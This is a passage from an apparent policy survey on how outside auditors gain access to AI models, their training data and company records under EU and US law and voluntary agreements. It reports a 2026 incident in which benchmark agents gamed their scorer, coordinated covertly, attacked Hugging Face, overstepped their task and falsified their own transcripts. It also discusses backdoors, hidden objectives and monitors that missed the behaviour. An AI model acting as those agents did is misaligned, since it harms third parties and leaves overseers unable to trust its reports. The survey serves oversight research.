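Attestation moves the auditor's trust from the developer to the chip's manufacturer. Its security also depends on who has physical access to the machine. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the trend is towards enclaves that trade some resistance to physical attack for speed. This may be acceptable to a customer who trusts a cloud company's data centre. It is poorly suited to auditing a developer that might cheat and keeps the machines in its own building, so a third party should host them.

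### Substitutes for handing over the data

Proving which model is in use doesn't show what the developer trained it on. Four kinds of evidence can partly substitute for access to the training data.

| Substitute | What goes in | What the auditor learns | Cost for a large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written summary | The developer's description of its sources | The general composition of the data | Small |
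| Search inside an enclave | The dataset and the auditor's search program | The results, and a hash of the dataset searched | Low for exact phrases, higher if a model must read every document |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a property | Private data and weights, and public commitments to both | The answer to one precise question, with proof that it is correct | Far more than computing the answer |
| Proof of training data | The data in order, the code, and copies of the model saved during training | Whether the stated data produced the model | Proportional to how much of the training the auditor repeats |

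Some laws now require a summary of the training data, but an accurate summary can still leave out the fault. "Restaurant reviews, half positive and half negative" could accurately describe data that taught a model to rely on the word "ambiance". No summary of ordinary length would mention 250 poisoned documents, and an honest developer might not know about them. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) assumes that developers avoid outright lies because the penalties may be severe, but points out that they can describe manipulation in vague terms at less risk.

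An auditor can use a search to answer more specific questions. If a scanner has reconstructed a possible trigger, the auditor can count the documents that contain it and ask for a few of them. The largest training set in Souly and colleagues' experiments had 260 billion tokens, or roughly a terabyte of text. A program that reads a gigabyte per second would search it in under 20 minutes. Having a language model read all of it would cost $26,000 at an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens. An auditor could instead have the model rate a random sample, as Lamerton and Roger did. These estimates are rough because the enclave pilots described above ran and trained models but did not search training data.

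The enclave can prove which dataset it searched but not that the dataset is complete. A developer could leave out the documents that would cause trouble. Publishing a hash of the data before training would stop the developer from removing documents after hearing the auditor's question, but the developer could still train on data the hash doesn't cover.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose the developer has published hashes $c_D$ and $c_w$ of its data $D$ and weights $w$. It can then prove that it knows files for which

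$$H(D) = c_D, \qquad H(w) = c_w, \qquad F(D, w) = y,$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $F$ is the auditor's question written as a computation, and $y$ is the answer. The question might be how many documents come from a certain newspaper. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues designed a protocol of this kind in 2024, in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*. It also includes a proof that training on the committed data produced the committed weights, so the developer can't simply commit to a harmless dataset it never used.

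Their protocol handled image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, which are much smaller than current language models. Schnabl and colleagues describe zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers as orders of magnitude slower than their enclave approach, and a proof of training has to cover far more computation. The auditor also has to know what to ask, because a proof that no document contains one phrase does not rule out a trigger with different wording.

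Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a method that uses less computation to check which data produced a model. The developer saves copies of the model during training and records the data used between them. The verifier picks some of these intervals, repeats the training and checks whether it reproduces the next saved copy. Models also retain recent examples better for a while, so the verifier can test whether a saved copy shows signs of recent training on the data that the developer claims to have used. The developer must commit in advance to the source of its random numbers, which makes it harder to plant a backdoor by tampering with those numbers, as Goldwasser and colleagues' construction does.

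This check can also miss a small addition to the training data. If the developer slipped extra documents into one interval, the verifier's chance of repeating that interval equals the share of the training it repeats. Repeating 1% of a training run that cost $100 million would cost about $1 million and give a 1% chance of choosing the right interval. The memory test doesn't help much, because the verifier can only test documents it knows about. The verifier also needs to use the data and the saved models, so the check protects the developer's secrets only if it runs in an enclave or on the developer's premises.

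Even with a perfect proof of training, a developer can still cheat by training many models on the same data and selecting the one that best suits its purposes, such as one that looks fair on the audited measure. According to *Adversarial Multiplicity*, an auditor who has the code and data and retrains the chosen model would get the same result and see nothing wrong. Registering the selection procedure before training could help if the auditor can also check the code and data.

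### Secrecy on both sides

Developers withhold their data to protect trade secrets and personal information and to avoid copyright claims. Bucknall and colleagues add that a developer that has mishandled data may also use secrecy to protect itself.

Auditors' strongest argument for direct access is that they often don't know what they are looking for. Bucknall and colleagues note that checking whether a dataset contains a given item may be enough for a copyright dispute, but probably not for a broad search for harmful material. The successful teams in Anthropic's auditing game could follow up on odd details in the data, and a fixed set of approved questions would have made that much harder. Auditors also need the data to interpret test results. GPT-4's ability to draw a unicorn in a graphics language seems less impressive if its training data contained many similar drawings.

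Auditors also need to keep some information secret, because a developer that sees the test questions can train on them, and questions about cyberattacks or weapons may be dangerous in themselves. Bucknall and colleagues call this a problem of mutual privacy, because each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. They argue that most proposals protect only the developer. In one proposed system for querying private models and data, the developer reads and approves all of the auditor's code. The zero-knowledge protocol of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also assumes that the developer can see the whole audit.

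Enclaves could protect both sides, but a developer will hesitate to run a secret program on its data if the output might contain copied text. Limiting the output to counts and short extracts would reduce that risk but make the data harder to explore. For open-ended searches, letting a few auditors read the data on the developer's premises seems better. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) recommends combining strict on-site rules with enclaves and confidentiality agreements. The developer could still watch what the auditors looked up, unless a neutral organisation ran the site.

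Bucknall and colleagues also suggest a neutral intermediary that sees everything and passes on only what each side needs. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control. External evaluations were voluntary when Bucknall and colleagues wrote in 2025, so a developer that disliked an evaluator's terms could refuse.

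## What laws and company agreements let auditors see

An auditor's access to a closed model depends on whether a law applies and, if none does, on what the developer agrees to. A developer can turn down a voluntary evaluation but risks a penalty if it ignores a legal order. European law gives some authorities a right to training data, mainly for systems with particular uses. American law mostly makes companies publish documents. The deepest access to the most advanced models comes from agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made with outside evaluators in the autumn of 2026.

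### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or forms part of a medical device. Each member state has market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale. Article 74 entitles them to full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to its training, validation and test data, as far as they need these for their work. They can examine the data over a remote connection, so the company may not have to hand over a copy.

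Source code is harder to get. The authority must give reasons, need the code to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and have first exhausted tests based on the data and documents or found them insufficient. Companies had lobbied against access to code. Casper and colleagues quote Google, which claimed in comments on an early draft that testing inputs and outputs would always be a better way to verify performance. They call the claim unsubstantiated.

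Article 74 gives a regulator access to a model's training data, whereas most outside auditors can only query the model. This access helps in finding learned shortcuts, because the regulator can search the data for cues without running the model.

Older EU product law (Regulation 2019/1020) gives authorities further ways to examine the system itself. They may obtain samples under a cover identity, so that a company can't easily give them a different model, and they may reverse-engineer those samples. The AI Act allows them to do both remotely.

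Some systems also need approval before they go on sale from a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. Under Annex VII, notified bodies get full access to the training, validation and test data where relevant, and must run their own tests if the company's don't satisfy them. If every other reasonable way of checking has failed, they can also demand the trained model with its relevant parameters, which is the Act's clearest right to a model's weights.

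Few developers will go through this procedure. Companies that sell software for hiring or credit scoring assess it themselves, so a lender's model can go on sale before any outsider has seen its data. Notified bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and AI in products that already needed outside approval, including many medical devices. A network that diagnoses COVID-19 from chest X-rays would probably fall into this group. A notified body with access to the data could have seen that the positive and negative images in the study by DeGrave and colleagues came from different sources.

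The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then the authorities have little to enforce, and nobody knows how they will interpret "full access" when a dataset is very large or contains personal information.

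### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Commission enforces them through its AI Office, which can proceed in steps:

1. Under Article 91, the Commission requests the developer's documentation and any other information it needs. The documentation has to describe the type and origin of the training data, how the developer selected and cleaned it, and how it looked for unsuitable sources.
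2. If this is not enough to judge whether the developer complies, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.
3. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.
4. It can request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must give its reasons and a deadline.
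5. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The phrase "further appropriate technical means" in Article 92 seems broad enough to include activations and gradients. Article 92 does not mention training data, though Article 74 does. The Commission could request a dataset as additional information under Article 91, but a developer could dispute whether that article covers the data itself. A regulator may therefore have a clearer right to the training data for a tool that screens job applications than to the training data for the language model inside it.

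These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Developers that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply with the rules.

The public gets a summary of the training content, which Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires even for free open-source models. In a template published in July 2025, the European Commission asks developers to name large public datasets and list the 10% of internet domains that supplied the most text, with a shorter list for small companies. An auditor who suspects that someone planted text on a particular website could check whether the site is listed. If it isn't, the model may still have learned from it, because the list leaves out most domains.

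The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta refused. For models that pose systemic risks, signatories must bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have searched for evaluators and found none. Evaluation teams should get access suited to the test, which can include activations, gradients and versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. They should also get relevant training data where appropriate.

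The words "suited" and "appropriate" are vague, and Charnock and colleagues wrote their paper partly because the Code doesn't specify what appropriate access means in practice. An evaluator that thinks the access is inadequate can complain or decline the work, but has no right of its own to demand more.

### Audits of large platforms

The EU has more experience with the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules cover services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, many of which use AI to recommend or remove content. The Act gives access to three groups.

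Article 37 requires each of these companies to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The company must give the auditors all relevant data, access to its premises and answers to their questions, and must not try to influence them. The auditors must not sell the company other services related to the audit in the 12 months before or after it, or audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. The first reports came out in late 2024. But the company chooses the auditors, and they check whether it met its legal duties, a much broader subject than whether one of its models has a hidden fault.

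Under Article 40, regulators can demand data and an explanation of how a company designed and tested its algorithms. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have also been able to request data to study systemic risks. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger its security or trade secrets. Much of the data researchers receive records what the platform showed to which users, so they can measure the effects of a recommendation model without seeing its weights.

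Article 72 of the EU's Digital Services Act allows the Commission to order access to databases and algorithms and to appoint outside experts. In January 2025 the Commission used its investigative powers under the Act to ask X, formerly Twitter, for internal documents about its recommendation system and access to some of its technical interfaces. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Both actions concerned a platform's conduct, and neither shows that the Commission could find a backdoor or a hidden objective in a model.

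### What American laws require

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. The city has enforced it since July 2023. The auditor must be independent of the software's developer and the employer, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. For each sex and ethnic group, the auditor computes

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most-selected group}}.$$

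If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

An auditor can calculate these ratios from a table of past applicants and results, and the law gives the auditor no right to see the model, its code or its training data. This limited access is defensible for measuring an average, since Goyal and colleagues found that access to a classifier's internals added little to estimates of approval gaps. But the auditor depends on whoever supplies the table, and can't tell from the ratios which features the software used.

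California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced AI models. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing those risks. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by reporting that. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

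SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state. According to Goyal and colleagues, the law defines these incidents so narrowly that the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not have to be reported. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. This protection may be more useful to an outsider looking for a concealed fault than anything in the published documents.

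Federal requirements for audits of frontier developers are still only proposals, including the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) of July 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge signed by several companies. The signatories agree to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but that commitment alone doesn't determine what the auditors can see.

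### Government testers who need permission

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested many leading models, initially under voluntary agreements. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that it had worked with both and that outside assessors of its o3 model received early versions as well as the final release candidates. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic describes ongoing testing of its systems and says governments have expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling that companies lack.

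A government institute can be well placed to judge a model's dangerous abilities, particularly when the relevant knowledge is secret. But it can test only what a company submits. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British institute for testing. A market surveillance authority with powers like those in Article 74 would not have needed Anthropic's consent.

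Companies have also hired or invited private testers. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates the company's support for independent tests of early models to GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams examined long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks, among other subjects. Most of these tests measure what a model can do, which an evaluator can find out by giving it tasks. Evaluators have needed more access to find out whether a model has a goal it conceals.

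### METR's desk at Anthropic

METR is a Californian nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In February and March 2026 it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk from AI agents working inside those companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

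In October 2026, Anthropic gave a METR team what it called employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. They can use internal tools roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors do, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own conclusions about risks, incidents and safety practices.

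Anthropic can't veto publication but can require METR to remove information in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. This matters because readers can't judge how much a missing passage would have changed the conclusion.

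Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face and others. These evaluators have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, pointed out that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat. Outsiders can't easily repeat a test that relies on confidential tools, so readers have to trust the people who ran it.

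### What METR could conclude about Anthropic's models

Two METR reviews of the same company report show how much an evaluator's conclusions depend on access. The report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), assesses the risks from the company's models, including the risk that they might act against their developers' intentions. It argues that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the expected harm from misalignment appearing only in certain contexts is low. The first kind of misalignment closely resembles the hidden objective, and the second the backdoor. Anthropic supported the first claim with its experience of earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of them.

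Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the access that METR's team later received, and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part, but it removed nothing. After Anthropic commented, the reviewers clarified some wording and improved their methodology but changed none of their conclusions.

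Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had indeed been low in July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

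Jurkovic and colleagues could therefore judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion but could not establish whether the models had hidden objectives. An argument that relies on models' limited abilities also gets weaker as models become more capable. Anthropic listed several ways it might be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that misalignment in particular contexts may be harder to find than it expects.

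METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), covered a different part of the report, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This time METR had extensive non-public data as well as the private version of the report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

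In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate for that indicator, but readers couldn't have known how close it was to two. Anthropic could also remove non-public information from METR's review, but METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on the removed material.

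### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, after Anthropic had promised to let evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The same month, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including that the company should have time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

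| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which tests models for deception | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, saved copies from training, relevant training data and monitoring records | Two reports, after OpenAI has requested redactions |
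| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of saved copies, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records | Findings, after redactions |
| Goodfire, which studies the internals of models | Problems that appear during training | Model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models, their unedited reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts | A report that covers released models only |

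Apollo's access comes closest to what the successful teams had in Anthropic's auditing game. It includes relevant training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR sets its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected, so it can follow up on something odd in a transcript. But METR can't examine a different run if the fault arose there.

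The agreements limit what Apollo Research can publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such conditions an essential part of the pilot.

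Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of one agreement. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment. The pilot includes at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and Transluce may not publish results about it. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes about access and redactions. If Transluce found a hidden objective in the internal model, the committee would learn about it but the public might not.

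Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Other researchers made the same objection to the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved. Von Arx thinks the limited access to employees is a serious loss because they can tell an evaluator what it has overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

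Von Arx's objection is particularly strong for accidental faults. In the auditing game, planning notes were left in the training data by mistake. An employee who knew about them could have told the auditors where to look, but the auditors wouldn't have known which employee to request an interview with.

### A few insiders or many outsiders

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external evaluators should work inside AI companies. Evaluators used to receive a model shortly before its release, but a company may use it internally for months before then, and a misaligned model could do serious harm in that time. Many risks also depend on company procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every internal use, which evaluators can't learn by querying the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and evaluators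 with records of its ordinary work can check whether it behaves differently outside tests.

Evaluators have found problems during short periods inside a company. METR's *Updates* list two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which evaluators spent three weeks attacking the company's internal monitoring of its AI agents. In both, the evaluators found new vulnerabilities in monitoring that a customer could not have tested.

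Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw. Gyges was writing before Anthropic published detailed terms in October, which removed Anthropic's veto over publication but don't give METR a legal right to stay.

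The shortage of staff may be easier to fix than the lack of authority. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But although Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners regulators place in large banks, the comparison fails on the point Gyges raises, because a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't dismiss its examiners. The independent experts the Commission can appoint under Article 92 would be closer to bank examiners because they would have a regulator's power behind them.

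Many outside auditors with less access would be harder for any one company to influence. They would also bring more ideas, which matters because the team without the data in the auditing game failed because it didn't know what to ask. If each of 20 teams independently had a 10% chance of thinking of the right question, the chance that at least one would think of it is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, about 88%. Real auditors read the same papers and use similar tools, so the benefit would be smaller.

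Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with much access and many independent ones with little. The better option depends on the kind of fault auditors are looking for. Many outsiders can measure biases and test for shortcuts, but the search for a hidden objective benefits from a few people who can read the training data.

Charnock and colleagues warn that wider access also creates security and capacity problems. A company has to protect every account it opens and find staff to answer each evaluator's questions. Attackers also target evaluators themselves. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues think technical measures and safeguards from other industries could probably contain these risks, so that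 more than a handful of evaluators could have deep access.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep, secure access to confidential information, and want the number of auditing organisations to grow quickly without losing quality. They recommend their lowest assurance level as a starting point for frontier companies, and the next level up, which includes access to subsets of the training data, as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. On this view, embedded teams are an early form of a larger auditing profession, which will develop only if the terms of access stop depending on what each company offers.

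### Towards common terms

Three proposals would make audits easier to compare. Charnock and colleagues describe access by its depth, the information that comes with it and the time available, and combine the first two into three levels:

- black-box access with minimal information
- grey-box access with substantial information
- white-box access with comprehensive information

Time should be listed separately because an evaluator can learn much less from the same access in six days than in four months. Their levels describe what an evaluator received, while those of Brundage and colleagues describe how much confidence to place in the result.

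The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, established the third proposal, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* explains that AEF-1 requires evaluators, among other things, to publish a policy on how they disclose vulnerabilities. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document its conditions at OpenAI. None of the three proposals obliges a developer to grant anything, but a published level would at least stop a company from using the same word for a week of queries and a four-month investigation.

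The table compares the main arrangements as of December 2026.

| Arrangement | Who gets access | Model and code | Training data | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 74 | Market surveillance authorities | Samples; source code as a last resort | Full access where needed | High-risk requirements postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| AI Act, Annex VII | Notified bodies | Own tests; weights as a last resort | Full access where needed | Same postponement |
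| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | AI Office and experts it appoints | Programming interface, other technical means, source code | Documentation; no explicit right to the data | In force since August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 53 | The public | None | Summary | Older models have until August 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent evaluators | Suited to the test, possibly including activations | Relevant data where appropriate | Voluntary |
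| Digital Services Act | Yearly auditors, approved researchers, the Commission | Explanations of algorithms; access if the Commission orders it | Mainly data about the platform's operation | In use |
| Local Law 144 | Independent auditor | None required | None; results for applicants | Enforced since 2023 |
| SB 53 | The public and the state | None | None | In force since January 2026 |
| UK and US institutes | Government testers | What the company agrees to | What the company agrees to | One refusal reported in September 2026 |
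| Anthropic and METR | Six METR staff | Internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's risk assessors | No separate public terms | Since October 2026 |
| OpenAI's pilots | Four organisations | Selected models and saved copies; internals for Goodfire | Relevant data for Apollo; training transcripts for METR and Transluce | Agreements announced in November 2026 |

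## Audits that missed problems or could not reach a conclusion

In several prominent cases, auditors could not answer the questions that mattered or gave answers that later proved wrong. A lack of access was often only part of the reason.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, giving outside investigators a rare chance to study misbehaviour that happened outside a planned experiment. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent tries to break into a piece of software through one specified vulnerability. The company launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but roughly 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. OpenAI's monitoring did not alert its staff, and the company learned of the breach only a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes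 technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI then invited METR to investigate. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and used about $400,000 worth of free credits to have OpenAI's models analyse the material.

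The investigators could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also had to ask for data because they could not search OpenAI's systems.

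OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators noted gaps in this set, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. The investigators tested the data's completeness by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of it. Other auditors could use the same check when a company has selected the evidence, if they have a second record to compare it with. Both records in this case came from OpenAI, but leaving the same events out of both would have been harder than leaving them out of one.

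METR concluded that the attack grew out of an attempt to cheat on the benchmark. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the benchmark's targets cannot be broken into through the specified vulnerability. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the software that scored them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that software worked. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the other agents.

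Some agents also falsified parts of their own transcripts. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. These cases were all small and obvious tests, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better-hidden ones. This is a serious problem for any audit that relies on transcripts, because giving the auditor more transcripts doesn't make them more trustworthy.

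Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them. Instances of this model made up the other 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was malicious or deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have detected any.

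### What the seven questions left out

OpenAI and METR had agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the benchmark contributed. OpenAI requested the last question. METR gave preliminary answers to all seven, but several other questions were outside the agreed scope.

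| Question left open | What might have answered it |
|---|---|
| How training produced the behaviour | Training records and copies of the model saved during training |
| Whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances | Experiments on the main model |
| Whether the incident was part of a wider pattern | Transcripts from earlier training and other tests |
| Whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were adequate | Access to its monitoring systems and security staff |
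| What the agents did after 13 July | Later transcripts |

OpenAI already knew of related events outside the dates it had set. In a public presentation, it said that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they had continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

An auditor without training records is least able to answer the question about training. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why the agents followed one another's requests. This fits what Slocum and colleagues found from the outside, that models asked other agents for help more often after being told of such training. METR could have looked for the cause more directly in OpenAI's training records, but that was outside its scope. OpenAI also removed from the published report some context about how it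 had trained and used the main model.

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from the removals pointed out in the text.

METR's dependence on being invited created a less visible pressure. METR acknowledges knowing that a report could discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating removals. It stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but an investigator with a legal right to enter would have had less reason to worry about future invitations.

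Goyal and colleagues call METR's work the only external investigation of the breach. OpenAI reports that the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings as an adviser to OpenAI. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did, but relies mainly on OpenAI to explain why its safeguards failed.

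More access would have helped in some ways, especially the ability to run experiments on the main model. But most of the open questions remained because the agreement excluded them. METR also praised OpenAI for answering questions and repeatedly supplying more data, so a reluctant company could have made the same six days much less productive.

### Hiring audits in New York

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The law, Local Law 144, gives auditors no right to see the software. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that its rules also leave the auditor to decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules don't specify whether the audit should cover the software alone or the whole hiring process.

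Most employers lease the software from a vendor. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's training data or the system itself.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they could find from the law's first 16 months, 116 in total, published in 44 reports. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data from real applicants, 16% used test data, and the rest did not make clear which. The rules allow test data when there is too little historical data, but they don't require it to be realistic. One audit used scores from a random-number generator and another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate, so neither can reveal anything about how the software treats real applicants.

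The rules let auditors combine historical data from several employers that use the same software, so an employer can publish an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found reports posted by different companies that seemed to contain the same results, with no explanation of why they matched.

The required measure can also hide a difference between groups. For software that scores applicants, the audit reports the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, but an employer may interview only the top tenth. If two groups' scores are normally distributed with the same average, but the second group's standard deviation is 20% smaller, half of each group scores above the median and the impact ratio is 1. At a cut-off that 10% of the first group passes, only about 5.5% of the second group passes, so the ratio is 0.55. An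 auditor could find this gap without the model's weights if the employer supplied the scores and its actual cut-off.

### Applicants missing from the figures

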